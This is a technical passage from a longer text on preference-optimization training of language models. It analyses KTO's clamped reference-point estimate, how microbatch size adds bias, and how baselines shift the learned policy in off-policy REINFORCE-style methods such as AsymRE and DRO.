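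With a separable loss, developers can also choose which examples share a batch. Cho (2026), in *Preference Packing*, made DPO training of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 2.62 times as fast by grouping examples of similar length, which reduces the time processors spend waiting for each other. Joining both responses to a prompt into one sequence, so that the model processes the prompt only once, raised the speedup to 3.22 times. Neither change affects the gradient of any pair.

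Grouping responses of similar length into microbatches would change KTO's loss, because log-ratios add up over tokens. Suppose the log-ratio of a response paired with an unrelated prompt averages 0.02 nats per token. The baseline would then be 2 nats for a microbatch of 100-token responses, 40 for one of 2,000-token responses, and 21 for an even mixture of the two. Grouping might help, since each response would be compared with a baseline on its own scale.

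### How noisy the KTO estimate is

KTO's estimate ẑ0 is the average of m mismatched log-ratios, or zero if that average is negative. If the log-ratios are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the unclamped average has a standard deviation of

τ = s/√m

Clamping adds a bias. Let X be the unclamped average, and suppose it is normally distributed around a true mean of zero. Half the time X is negative and the estimator returns zero. The other half contributes

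E[max(0, X)] = ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2τ²)/(τ√(2π)) dx = τ/√(2π) = s/√(2πm)

The table uses s = 20 nats. Its last column shows the effect on a positive example with a log-ratio of 20 and a negative example with a log-ratio of −20, at β = 0.1. If z0 were at its true value of zero, each example would have half of their combined weight.

| Examples behind the estimate (m) | Noise before clamping (nats) | Bias from clamping (nats) | Effective proportion of positives |
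|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 65% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 63% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 32 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 55% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 54% |

Halving the noise or the bias takes four times as many examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that clamping adds an upward bias but also reduces variance.

The clamp adds the most bias when the true mean is close to zero. For a true mean of μ, the clamped estimate averages μΦ(μ/τ) + τφ(μ/τ), where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. If μ is 20 nats and τ is 10, the bias is only 0.08 nats, because the unclamped average rarely falls below zero.

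The spread s is zero at the first training step, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and grows as they diverge. It also grows with response length. If the log-ratio of each token varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, s would be 20 for a response of 1,600 tokens and 50 for one of 10,000. In real text, the log-ratios of neighboring tokens often shift together, which would make s larger.

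This bias also appears in training logs. The "kl" value that Hugging Face's trainer records is an average of clamped estimates. With s at 20 and four examples per estimate, the logged value would be near 4 nats even if the true mean were zero. Two runs with different microbatch sizes can therefore log different values for the same policy.

### Eight microbatches of 4 and one of 32

Accumulation reduces the noise in the baselines but not their bias. With s at 20 and a true mean of zero, the clamped baseline of a single microbatch of 32 averages 1.4 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.1. For a microbatch of 4, it averages 4.0 nats, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Averaging eight of these smaller microbatches brings the standard deviation back to 2.1, and averaging 80 would bring it down to 0.65, but the expected value is 4.0 in both cases.

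The same holds for the gradient, to a first approximation. A smaller microbatch has a larger error in its baseline, but the effective batch contains more microbatches, and the two effects cancel. The noise the baseline adds to an update therefore depends mainly on the size of the effective batch, while the bias depends on the size of the microbatch. In the example above, the effective proportion of positives is 63% with eight microbatches of 4 and 55% with one microbatch of 32.

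All examples in a microbatch use the same baseline, so an error in it shifts the balance between positives and negatives for the whole microbatch instead of averaging out across examples. Suppose one microbatch has a baseline of 0 and the next has a baseline of 15, and both contain positives at 20 nats and negatives at −20. The positives have 50% of the weight per example in the first microbatch and 89% in the second.

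Removing the clamp would not make the two setups equivalent, because the baseline also passes through the nonlinear function σ′. For a baseline error with variance s²/m, the average weight changes by roughly

½ β² (s²/m) σ‴(β[r − z0])

where σ‴ is the third derivative of σ. The change is negative near the peak of σ′ and positive on its outer slopes. With an unclamped noise of 10 nats and β at 0.1, an example exactly at the reference point loses 17% of its weight on average, and one that is 20 nats away gains 10%. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, faster than the bias from clamping, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

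The two-pass method described earlier for contrastive learning would give KTO one baseline for the whole effective batch with almost no overhead. The trainer already scores the mismatched pairs in a separate forward pass without gradients, and the policy's parameters do not change between accumulation steps. It could therefore score all eight sets of mismatched pairs first, average the results, clamp the average once and then process the eight microbatches for their gradients. The number of passes through the model would stay the same. The equivalent change in contrastive learning requires extra computation because the gradient there also flows through the part that the examples share.

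### Microbatches without positive examples

Small microbatches often contain no positive examples when negatives are much more common. If a fraction p of the dataset is positive, a random microbatch of m examples has no positives with probability (1 − p)^m. With one positive for every ten negatives, p is 1/11 and this probability is (10/11)^m.

| Microbatch size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
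| Chance of no positives | 83% | 68% | 47% | 22% | 5% |

The distribution of positives among microbatches does not affect an unpaired separable loss, such as binary cross-entropy or APO-zero. An effective batch of 32 has a 5% chance of containing no positives, whether or not the developer splits it into microbatches. An all-negative batch makes that update less representative, but the expected gradient stays correct.

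Losses that compare the two classes are affected more. BCO cannot compute a midpoint from an all-negative microbatch, so it relies on averages from earlier steps. Unpaired RPO and AOT get no gradient from such a microbatch because it has no positives to compare with the negatives. With one positive for every ten negatives, one microbatch of 32 examples gives RPO about 82 comparisons on average, while eight microbatches of 4 give it about 8 in total.

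KTO can still compute its loss, but the baseline then comes only from negative responses. Suppose that after unrelated prompts, positive responses have an average log-ratio of 16 nats and negative responses have −16. Four negatives average −16, which the clamp raises to 0. One positive and three negatives average −8, which the clamp usually raises to 0 too. Even a microbatch of 32 would average about −13. If the classes differ this much, KTO's baseline is close to zero at every microbatch size, and the loss behaves much like APO-zero.

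With balanced data, the same gap between the classes makes each example's baseline depend on its own label, because the example's response supplies one of the m mismatched log-ratios. If the class averages differ by d nats, the unclamped baseline is on average d/m higher for a positive example than for a negative one. If d is 32, the difference is 16 nats in a microbatch of 2, 8 nats in one of 4 and 1 nat in one of 32. A higher baseline keeps positives with high log-ratios near the peak of σ′. A lower baseline would do the same for negatives with low log-ratios, but the clamp prevents it from going below zero.

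A developer can avoid these problems with stratified sampling, which puts a fixed number of each class in every microbatch. The label mix is then the same for all examples, so the d/m difference disappears. The baseline is also less noisy. Suppose half the examples are positive, the class averages are 16 and −16, and the standard deviation within each class is 12, so the overall standard deviation s is 20. With random microbatches of 4, the baseline noise is 10 nats before clamping. With two examples of each class per microbatch, it drops to 6 nats because only the variation within each class remains. If the true mean is zero, the clamping bias falls from 4.0 to 2.4 nats.

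A microbatch needs at least 11 examples to preserve a ratio of one positive to ten negatives. A microbatch of 4 with one positive raises the share of positives from 9% to 25%, so positives are more than three times as frequent relative to negatives. Giving positives a weight of 0.3 would restore the original balance.

Some code averages the loss separately over each class in a microbatch and adds the two averages, which is meant to give imbalanced classes equal weight. But the positive average is missing whenever a microbatch has no positives. With one positive for every ten negatives, positives would get only 24% of the total weight with microbatches of 4 and 49% with microbatches of 32, before the loss applies its own weighting. The 2025 code of Hugging Face's KTO trainer avoids this problem by averaging over all examples. It also creates an empty list for a missing class, because otherwise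 the step that collects results from several devices would hang.

### How TRL forms its microbatches

The same code creates the mismatched pairs once, before training. It divides the dataset into consecutive blocks the size of one device's batch, shifts the responses within each block by one place, and stores each shifted response in an extra column next to the original example. The trainer reads the rows in order, so each block reaches a device as one microbatch.

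The baseline should come from the same responses as the loss. If the trainer shuffled the rows, the stored pairs would still be mismatched, but the baseline and the loss would no longer use the same responses. Storing the pairs also lets the reference model score them once before training, so only the policy needs an extra pass at each step.

With sequential reading, each example is batched with the same examples in every pass through the data, whereas ordinary shuffling would regroup them each time. If a dataset listed all its positives first, almost every microbatch would contain only one class, and the policy would train on positives for a long time before seeing any negatives. Developers therefore need to shuffle the data themselves before training. They can also order it to stratify the microbatches, for example by alternating positives and negatives from different prompts.

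Each device averages its own mismatched log-ratios, and the trainer then averages the results across devices and clamps the final number. Clamping on each device first would make the bias as large as on a single device. The code does not average across accumulation steps, so the baselines for an effective batch of 32 can differ with the hardware. The table again assumes a true mean of zero and an s of 20 nats.

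| Devices | Examples per device | Accumulation steps | Examples behind each estimate | Noise before clamping | Bias from clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 32 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

A developer who copies another team's batch size but accumulates gradients to reach it on fewer processors will therefore train on a slightly different loss. The trainer also estimates the baseline from each evaluation batch, so changing the evaluation batch size can change the reported validation loss of an unchanged model.

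The code stops with an error if a device's batch size is 1, because the baseline would equal the example's own log-ratio whenever that is positive. The difference r − z0 would then stay at zero, and the example would keep its maximum weight however high its log-ratio rose. A single example left over at the end of the dataset is also paired with its own response, but one row has little effect.

Custom implementations can accidentally introduce other dependencies on batch composition. In *Verify the correctness of implementation of KTO*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a programmer asks why the loss and rewards fluctuate when training GPT-2. Some fluctuation is normal with small microbatches, but the code also has a fault. It pads all prompts to the length of the longest one in the batch, then ignores that many positions at the start of every sequence. If one prompt has 150 tokens, another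 example with a 20-token prompt and a 100-token response has its entire response ignored. Its log-ratio becomes zero, and it contributes nothing to the update. The same example would train normally in a batch of short prompts.

The programmer's estimate of z0 is more promising. At each position in a mismatched response, it compares the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary. This gives the KL divergence between their next-token predictions, which cannot be negative, so the estimate needs no clamp and avoids the bias a clamp introduces. Averaging over the vocabulary also removes the noise from using only one token per position. The estimate is still computed on text that answers another prompt, so it does not equal the policy's true KL divergence.

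### Recommended batch sizes

Ethayarajh and colleagues say KTO needs a microbatch of at least 2 and generally recommend an effective batch of 8 to 128. They use 32 in all their experiments. Hugging Face recommends at least 4 examples per step and an effective batch of 16 to 128. It does not say whether "per step" counts the examples on all devices, though the 2025 code pools examples across devices.

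Neither source gives measurements to support its minimum. The formulas above do not suggest a natural threshold at 2 or 4 either, since the noise and bias shrink smoothly as m grows. The size a developer needs depends on β and s, because the loss multiplies any error in the baseline by β. Keeping the clamping bias below 0.1 in the argument of σ′ requires

m ≥ β²s²/(2π × 0.01)

With s at 20 nats, this gives 64 examples at β = 0.1 and nearly 1,600 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.01 the bias is below 0.1 at any size. A minimum of 4 may therefore be ample or far too small, depending on the run.

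The two sources also disagree about the learning rate, which determines how far a noisy gradient moves the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the AdamW optimizer. Hugging Face says the rate should typically not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models when β = 0.1. With plain gradient descent, a fivefold increase in the learning rate makes the random part of each step five times as large, and offsetting that increase would take a batch 25 times as large. Neither source explains how its recommended learning rate should change with batch size.

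### Training with a listed microbatch of 1

Some papers list a microbatch size below both minimums for their KTO runs. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two web-search agents, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 10,672 complete search sessions, half of them labeled desirable. They list a microbatch of 1 and a global batch of 16, with β at 0.1 and sequences of up to 128,000 tokens.

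The paper defines the baseline as the KL divergence averaged over the dataset's prompts but does not explain how it was estimated. A single example cannot supply a mismatched pair, so the listed settings do not determine what the loss was.

Packing is one possible explanation. Chen and colleagues used it in the KTO stage, and for the earlier fine-tuning stage they used Swift, an open-source training framework. Swift's *Command Line Arguments* describes packing as combining several complete examples into one long sample while keeping them invisible to each other. If the KTO stage worked the same way, a "microbatch of 1" could have held several sessions. A 128,000-token sample can hold three 40,000-token sessions but only one 70,000-token session, so the number of examples used for each estimate would have varied.

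The software may instead have pooled estimates across devices. Each copy of the 9-billion-parameter model was spread over 16 processors, so pooling all 16 examples in a single pass would have taken 256 processors. Another option is to create the mismatched pairs before training, as Hugging Face does, but in blocks larger than the microbatch. The estimate would then be valid but very noisy. With an s of 50 nats, which is plausible for such long responses, an estimate from a single mismatched pair would have a noise of 50 nats and, if the true mean were zero, a clamping bias of 20 nats.

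The results do not settle the question. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, KTO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0% and the larger model's from 65.0% to 66.5%. DPO lowered them to 49.5% and 63.5%. KTO's gains are only seven and three questions, and Chen and colleagues note that the differences have not been shown to be statistically significant. The training evidently did not collapse, but a fixed baseline of zero might have produced similar scores.

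### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary KTO's microbatch size while holding everything else constant. The tests of RPO and AOT varied the number of examples per processor, but those losses use the batch differently from KTO, and the RPO tests also changed other settings. The contrastive learning experiment had this design but used a different kind of loss.

A suitable test for KTO would keep the effective batch at 32 and estimate the baseline from 2, 4, 8 or all 32 examples, with the same data order and several random seeds. It could compute the gradients in identical microbatches, so that only the baseline differed. Running the test at a low and a high β would show whether the effect grows as the formulas predict. Recording the average before clamping would show how large s becomes in practice, which determines whether the biases calculated here are serious or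 negligible.

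## Why a baseline changes the learned policy when the data are fixed

The noise and bias described in the previous section come from estimating a baseline with too few examples. With fixed data, even an exact baseline changes the policy that training produces.

### Why the on-policy proof fails

When responses are sampled from the policy, a baseline's contribution to the expected update, −b(x) times the average of ∇log π_θ(y|x), is zero, so the usual aim is to choose the baseline that leaves the least noise. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies the prompt's expected reward as the best choice. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, add that this holds only if successes and failures move the model about equally.

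When a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, a baseline of 0 trains only on successes and a baseline of 1 trains only on failures. Decugis and colleagues show that the expected update is still the same, which follows from the zero average.

This equivalence breaks down when the responses come from another distribution μ, such as an older model or human writers. The average is then

E_{y∼μ}[∇log π_θ(y|x)] = −∇KL(μ‖π_θ)

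because the only part of KL(μ‖π_θ) that depends on θ is the average of −log π_θ over the data. The right-hand side is generally zero only when the policy already matches the data as closely as it can.

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Each response has its own logit, the unnormalized score that a softmax turns into a probability. The derivative of log π_θ with respect to the first logit is 0.2 for the first response and −0.8 for the second. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this derivative is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If each response makes up half the data, the average is −0.3. A baseline of 1 adds 0.3 to the expected update of the first logit, which moves the policy further from the data. A baseline of −1 subtracts 0.3, which moves the policy closer to the data.

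### What a baseline adds to the loss

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, turn this observation into a formula. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, applied to fixed data without any correction. For one prompt and a baseline c, the expected update is E_{y∼μ}[(R(y) − c)∇log π_θ(y)], which minimizes

L = −Σ_y μ(y)(R(y) − c) log π_θ(y)

The part that contains c is c Σ_y μ(y) log π_θ(y), which equals −c KL(μ‖π_θ) plus a constant. Splitting the rest by the sign of the reward gives

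L = W⁺ KL(μ⁺‖π_θ) − W⁻ KL(μ⁻‖π_θ) − c KL(μ‖π_θ) + constant

Here μ⁺ is the data distribution restricted to responses with positive rewards and reweighted by those rewards, and W⁺ is the sum of μ(y)R(y) over those responses. μ⁻ and W⁻ are defined the same way for responses with negative rewards, using the absolute values of the rewards.

The first term makes the policy imitate rewarded responses, and the second drives it away from penalized ones. The third depends only on the baseline c. A negative c pulls the policy toward all responses in the data, whether rewarded or penalized, and a positive c pushes it away from them. The KL divergence in this third term averages over the data, while the one in KTO's reference point averages over the policy's own responses.

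For example, a dataset might contain a correct answer 25% of the time, with a reward of 1, and a wrong one 75% of the time, with a reward of 0.

| Baseline c | Weight on the correct answer, μ(R − c) | Weight on the wrong answer | Final probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.75 | 7.5 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| −0.1 | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | approaches 1 |
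| 0.1 | 0.225 | −0.075 | approaches 1 |

When both weights are positive, each answer's final probability is its share of the total weight. With a very low baseline, the policy therefore reproduces the answer frequencies in the data, and it improves as the baseline rises toward zero.

The last two rows lead to the same policy, but the loss approaches a minimum of zero when c is 0 and has no lower bound when c is 0.1. With c at 0.1, once the wrong answer is rare, each further thousandfold cut in its probability lowers the loss by 0.52.

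On-policy training avoids this problem because the policy trains on its own samples, which contain the wrong answer less often as the policy becomes less likely to write it. In a fixed dataset, the wrong answer still makes up 75% of the examples, however unlikely the policy has become to write it.

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that stability is generally guaranteed only if the baseline is as low as the lowest reward. No response then has a negative weight, but the worst responses have zero weight, so the policy learns nothing specific from them. Their own method instead multiplies the weight of each negative example by π_θ(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. If a wrong answer is a tenth as likely under the policy as in the data, the downward push on it is also a tenth as strong.

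### Baselines below, at and above the average reward

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) places the critical point higher, at the average reward in the data. Its method, AsymRE, uses the same uncorrected update and treats the baseline as a setting to tune. The name refers to the asymmetry the baseline creates by emphasizing successes when it is low and failures when it is high.

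They prove where training ends when each response has its own logit and the updates are exact. Let R̄ be the average reward under μ. If c is below R̄, the policy converges to

π(y) = max(0, μ(y)(R(y) − c) − τ) / (R̄ − c)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting policy does not matter. If c equals R̄, only the responses with the largest μ(y)(R(y) − c) survive, and there is usually just one. If c is above R̄, the starting policy can decide which response survives.

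If three responses with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 make up 10%, 60% and 30% of the data, the average reward is 0.46.

| Baseline c | Final probability of the best response | Of the middle response | Of the worst response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.46 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

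Every policy in the table has a higher average reward than the data, as the theorem guarantees when the baseline is below the data's average. But once c reaches 0.4, the policy no longer produces the best response, because that response is rare in the data and the middle response has a larger total weight. When c is 0.8, well above the average, the policy converges to the middle response if it starts from the data distribution and to the best response if it starts with equal probabilities.

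Losing a response matters most when developers repeat the process, using each trained policy to write the next dataset. With the baseline c at 0, the probability of the best response reaches 96% after ten rounds. With c at 0.3, it starts lower but reaches 99.7%, because a higher baseline widens the relative gap between good and mediocre rewards. With c at 0.45, it falls to zero in the first round and stays there. Arnal and colleagues prove that repeated training always reaches the highest reward if the baseline is below a certain threshold, but that a baseline far below it slows progress.

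Their simulation with 100 possible actions follows the same pattern. The average reward in the data was 0.54, and the best action had a reward of 0.999. The highest reward after a single round was about 0.89, with the baseline slightly below the average. Once the baseline reached the average, the policy put all its probability on one action. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 ended with lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

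They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. The baseline was the average reward of eight answers to the same problem plus an offset, and an updated copy of the model wrote new answers every 250 steps. Accuracy tended to improve as the offset rose toward zero, then collapsed at zero and above. All seven Llama runs with an offset of 0 collapsed, while an offset of −0.1 kept training stable.

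This offset affects some problems more than others. When half of a group's eight answers are correct, it changes the weight of each correct answer from 1 to 1.1 and of each wrong answer from −1 to −0.9. When all eight are wrong, the group average is −1 and every answer gets a weight of 0.1, so the update makes them all more likely. Decugis and colleagues show in general that a fixed offset disturbs the balance between successes and failures least on problems of medium difficulty. With an offset of −0.1, the total upward push is 1.2 times the downward push when the model succeeds on half its attempts, and 2.1 times when it succeeds on a tenth.

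*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared AsymRE with GRPO on off-policy data. GRPO is a widely used method that also subtracts the average reward of several answers to one prompt. AsymRE averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, but GRPO scored higher on the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME. GRPO also clips its updates, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to the baseline alone.

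### Why the two stability conditions differ

In the three-response example, Le Roux and colleagues' condition would require a baseline of at most 0, the lowest reward, while Arnal and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence with any baseline below 0.46. The two results describe different things, so both are correct.

Le Roux and colleagues ask whether the loss has a lower limit, while Arnal and colleagues ask whether the probabilities settle. The latter's proof shows that the logits may never settle. With c at 0.3, the worst response has a weight of −0.09. At a learning rate of 1, its logit keeps falling by about 0.09 per step, while the other two each keep rising by about 0.045. After 1,000 steps, the gap is roughly 135. The probabilities stop changing noticeably long before then, because the softmax gives the worst response a probability near zero once the gap is large.

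A growing gap is harmless when every response has its own logit. But a language model shares parameters across responses, so a gradient that never vanishes on one response also affects the others. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem with group averages. The weights in a group sum to zero, but each multiplies a log-probability, so the positive and negative parts of the loss don't cancel when those log-probabilities differ in size.

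The language model runs stayed stable with baselines far above the lowest reward of −1, but this does not refute the stricter condition. The model wrote new answers every 250 steps, so responses it had learned to avoid dropped out of the data. The runs also used a very low learning rate. The same baseline might not be safe for many passes through a fixed dataset, as is usual with offline preference losses.

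*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training that meets the stricter condition, with nonnegative rewards and no baseline. Between data refreshes, each step moves the policy toward the data distribution reweighted by reward. The paper proves that for policies with one logit per response, this process reaches the best response if the refreshes continue, no matter how many steps separate them.

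Old data can even help. If a weak policy gives the best of three responses a probability of 0.01, on-policy training can take on the order of 10,000 steps to move away from inferior responses. Refreshing the data only about every 100 steps reduces this to the order of 460 steps, with constant factors ignored in both figures. A reweighted fixed dataset always contains the best response, so the policy cannot drop it before the next refresh.

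### The one baseline that preserves the optimal policy

These analyses leave out the KL penalty that offline preference losses inherit from their original objective. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, include it and ask which updates leave the optimal policy alone. They consider the form

E_{y∼μ}[ω(y)(R(x,y) − βr(x,y) − b(x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

where ω(y) is a weight that may depend on the policy, and the βr term is present only when there is a KL penalty. An update is consistent if it is zero at the optimal policy, so that training which arrives there stays there.

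Without a KL penalty, a consistent update needs weights proportional to π_opt(y|x)/μ(y|x), at least for every response whose reward differs from the baseline. These importance weights correct for the difference between the policy and the source of the data. They are impractical for long responses because each weight is a product of per-token probability ratios, so the weights vary widely and a few responses dominate every update. If the policy gives every token in a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the source does, the weight is about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

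A KL penalty allows a second solution, with no importance weights. For the optimal policy, as in DRO,

R(x,y) − βr(x,y) = β log Z(x)

for every response y. The right-hand side is the optimal soft value, the quantity that DRO's value network learns. If the baseline b(x) equals it, the expression in parentheses is zero for every response, and the update is zero whatever distribution the data came from.

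In the two-response example that introduced DPO, the left-hand side is 1 − 0.5 × 0.57 for the better response and 0 + 0.5 × 1.43 for the worse one. Both equal 0.717, which is β log Z.

With a baseline of 0, both responses would have a residual of 0.717, and the update would move the policy back toward the data. With a baseline of 2, both residuals would be −1.283, and the update would move the policy away from the data. Fixing V at the wrong value therefore changes the policy that DRO learns.

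The soft value is hard to compute directly, but at the optimum R − βr equals it for every response to the prompt, so the average of R − βr over any set of those responses does too. Cao and colleagues therefore use the group mean, the average of R − βr over several recorded responses to one prompt. They show that the resulting update minimizes the variance of R − βr within each prompt.

When a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the sample variance is ½(1 − u)², where u is β times the difference between their log-ratios. This is half the IPO loss, so IPO is equivalent to using a prompt-level group mean as the baseline with the smallest usable group, two responses. With only one response per prompt, the mean equals that response's own value and the update is zero, so ordinary unpaired data cannot supply this baseline.

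The argument also requires the model's choice to fully determine the next state. That holds when a model writes text, because each new token is added to what came before. It can fail for an agent whose tools or users respond unpredictably.

AsymRE's group mean averages fixed rewards, so when it is the baseline, the weights never shrink and the policy collapses onto a few responses. Cao and colleagues' group mean includes the KL penalty, so each response's weight shrinks as its log-ratio approaches the right value. The group mean is therefore the correct baseline in their analysis, whereas in AsymRE it is the baseline at which collapse begins.

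### Averaging over the batch instead of the prompt

Generating several responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, and some methods average rewards over the whole batch instead. *BASIS* (2026) contrasts GRPO with REINFORCE++, which subtracts the average reward of all responses in the batch, and warns that this shared baseline may fit individual prompts poorly.

A baseline that fits a prompt poorly mainly adds noise in on-policy training, but with fixed data it changes what the model learns about that prompt. Suppose a batch contains an easy prompt with an average reward of 0.9 and a hard one with an average of 0.1, so the shared baseline is 0.5. In Arnal and colleagues' terms, this baseline is safely below the critical point for the easy prompt and far above it for the hard one. If the easy prompt were instead batched with one that averaged 0.98, the baseline would be 0.94, which is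 above the easy prompt's critical point.

A KL penalty does not solve this, because the soft value is also lower for hard prompts than for easy ones. A single baseline set between the two soft values would push the policy away from the recorded answers for the hard prompt and toward those for the easy prompt, including the wrong ones. RPO's comparisons across prompts have the same weakness.

### Why a lower baseline acts as pessimism

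The group mean preserves the optimal policy, but training may not reach it. The variance loss compares only recorded responses, so it does not limit how much probability moves to unrecorded ones. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two. If the policy cuts the probability of both by a factor of ten, both log-ratios fall by 2.3 nats and the variance stays the same. The freed probability goes to the third response, which may be much worse. DPO has the same problem because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios.

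Cao and colleagues close the gap by lowering the baseline by a constant δ, as AsymRE does. This adds δE_{y∼μ}[∇log π_θ(y|x)] to the update, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the recorded responses, weighted by δ. The added term is also Le Roux and colleagues' KL term with c = −δ. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes AsymRE's offset as imitation of an older version of the policy. In the three-response case, cutting the probabilities of the recorded responses tenfold now raises the loss by 2.3δ, so even a small δ rules out that change.

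Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this kind of caution "pessimism". The learner treats an action as bad when the data contain no evidence about it. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, training with the lower baseline is equivalent to a game against an adversary. The adversary chooses, from the reward functions that fit the data, the one that makes the policy look worst, and the policy maximizes its return under that function. A policy that relies on unrecorded responses does badly because the adversary can give them low rewards.

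The two baselines come with different requirements for the data:

- With the plain group mean, the data must cover the responses of every policy that training could produce. The guaranteed error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.
- With the lower baseline, the data only need to cover the policy that serves as the standard of comparison, such as the optimal one. The error shrinks at the same rate if δ does too.

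With eight responses to each of 128 prompts, δ is 0.039. Because δ is not zero, the optimal policy is no longer exactly stationary, but the discrepancy disappears as the data grow.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A policy made six two-way choices, gaining 1 for each good choice and losing 1 for each bad one, and the recorded behavior made the good choice 97% of the time. The table gives the median shortfall from the optimal return and the average number of the policy's six choices that never appeared in the data at that point.

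| Baseline lowered by δ | Shortfall | Choices absent from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.366 | 0.853 |
| 0.0039 | 0.0027 | 0.0033 |
| 0.0387 (the formula's value) | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.309 | 0.0041 | 0.00003 |
| 3.87 | 0.0425 | 0.000003 |
| Imitation only | 0.0574 | 0 |

A tenth of the recommended shift was enough to reduce the shortfall about 500-fold. More data did not make the shift unnecessary. In a version where only one choice in 1,000 was bad, training without the shift left a shortfall near 1.5 even with a million groups of recorded attempts.

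The shift also failed when the data did not cover the optimal policy. In one test, a large β made the optimal policy take the bad choice 22% of the time, but that choice made up only 1% of the recorded choices. The shortfall was 0.77 with the shift and 0.78 without it.

The proof for the lower baseline assumes that the set of available policies contains the normalized geometric average of any two of its members. Cao and colleagues note that this may not hold for language models, which set probabilities one token at a time, and leave the problem open. The pessimism guarantee is therefore a reason to expect a benefit for real language models, but it does not prove one.

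### What carries over to KTO

None of these theorems covers KTO, because its baseline z0 is inside the function σ, but some of the reasoning still applies directly. The average of ∇log π_θ over recorded responses is not zero, so any change in z0 that alters the examples' weights generally alters the learned policy, even if the estimate of z0 is exact.

The direction of the effect can be the reverse of REINFORCE's, however. Suppose that at some moment all positive examples have a weight of w₊ and all negative examples a weight of w₋. KTO's update is then the same, up to an overall factor, as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 and a baseline of

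c = (w₋ − w₊)/(w₋ + w₊)

In the earlier example with a positive at 20 nats, a negative at −20 and β at 0.1, this implied baseline is 0 when z0 is 0, −0.63 when z0 is 10, and −0.87 when z0 is 20. Raising KTO's reference point acts like lowering the baseline in REINFORCE and pulls the policy toward the data. Equal class weights put c at 0, which is the average reward if half the examples are positive. By analogy with AsymRE, a positive z0 would then put the implied baseline on the safer side of the critical point.

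The analogy holds only for a single step, because KTO's weights change as the log-ratios move. The change also protects KTO from the unlimited loss that Le Roux and colleagues describe. KTO's loss for a negative example cannot fall below zero, and the example's weight shrinks as the response becomes less likely, though much more slowly than their capped importance weight. If the reference model produced the data, z0 is 0 and β is 0.1, a response that has become 1,000 times less likely keeps 89% of KTO's maximum weight but only 0.1% of its importance weight.

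The baseline in Cao and colleagues' result is the soft value, which equals the optimal policy's expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The result therefore does not justify setting z0 to the exact KL divergence. In the two-response example, the soft value is 0.717 and the KL divergence is 0.33 nats. Even subtracting the correct baseline inside σ would not cancel each example's gradient, because KTO's weight is largest when the log-ratio equals z0.

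The comparison with pessimism is even looser. A positive z0 can favor imitation over suppression, as a lower baseline does, but this effect weakens when imitation is most needed. If the policy moves probability to unrecorded responses and every recorded log-ratio falls far below z0, KTO's weights on all the recorded responses approach zero. In contrast, the imitation term in Cao and colleagues' update keeps its full strength δ however far the policy has drifted.

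## How much weight to give positive and negative examples

When the data is fixed, a baseline changes the learned policy partly by changing how much of the update comes from positive examples. Published advice on this balance conflicts. The KTO paper recommends giving positive examples 50 to 60% of the weight, while Le Roux and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems peaked when positives had 10 to 20%.

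### Sampling, class weights and baselines

A developer can set the balance between positive and negative examples by drawing one class more often (as Diffusion-KTO did), multiplying each class's loss by a weight (such as KTO's λ_D and λ_U), or moving the baseline.

To see how a baseline does the same job, suppose that positive examples have a reward of 1, negative examples have a reward of −1, and the baseline c lies between −1 and 1. REINFORCE multiplies each example's gradient by its reward minus c, so a positive example gets a weight of 1 − c and a negative one gets 1 + c in the opposite direction. If a fraction p of the examples are positive, the effective proportion of positives is

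p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)] = p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

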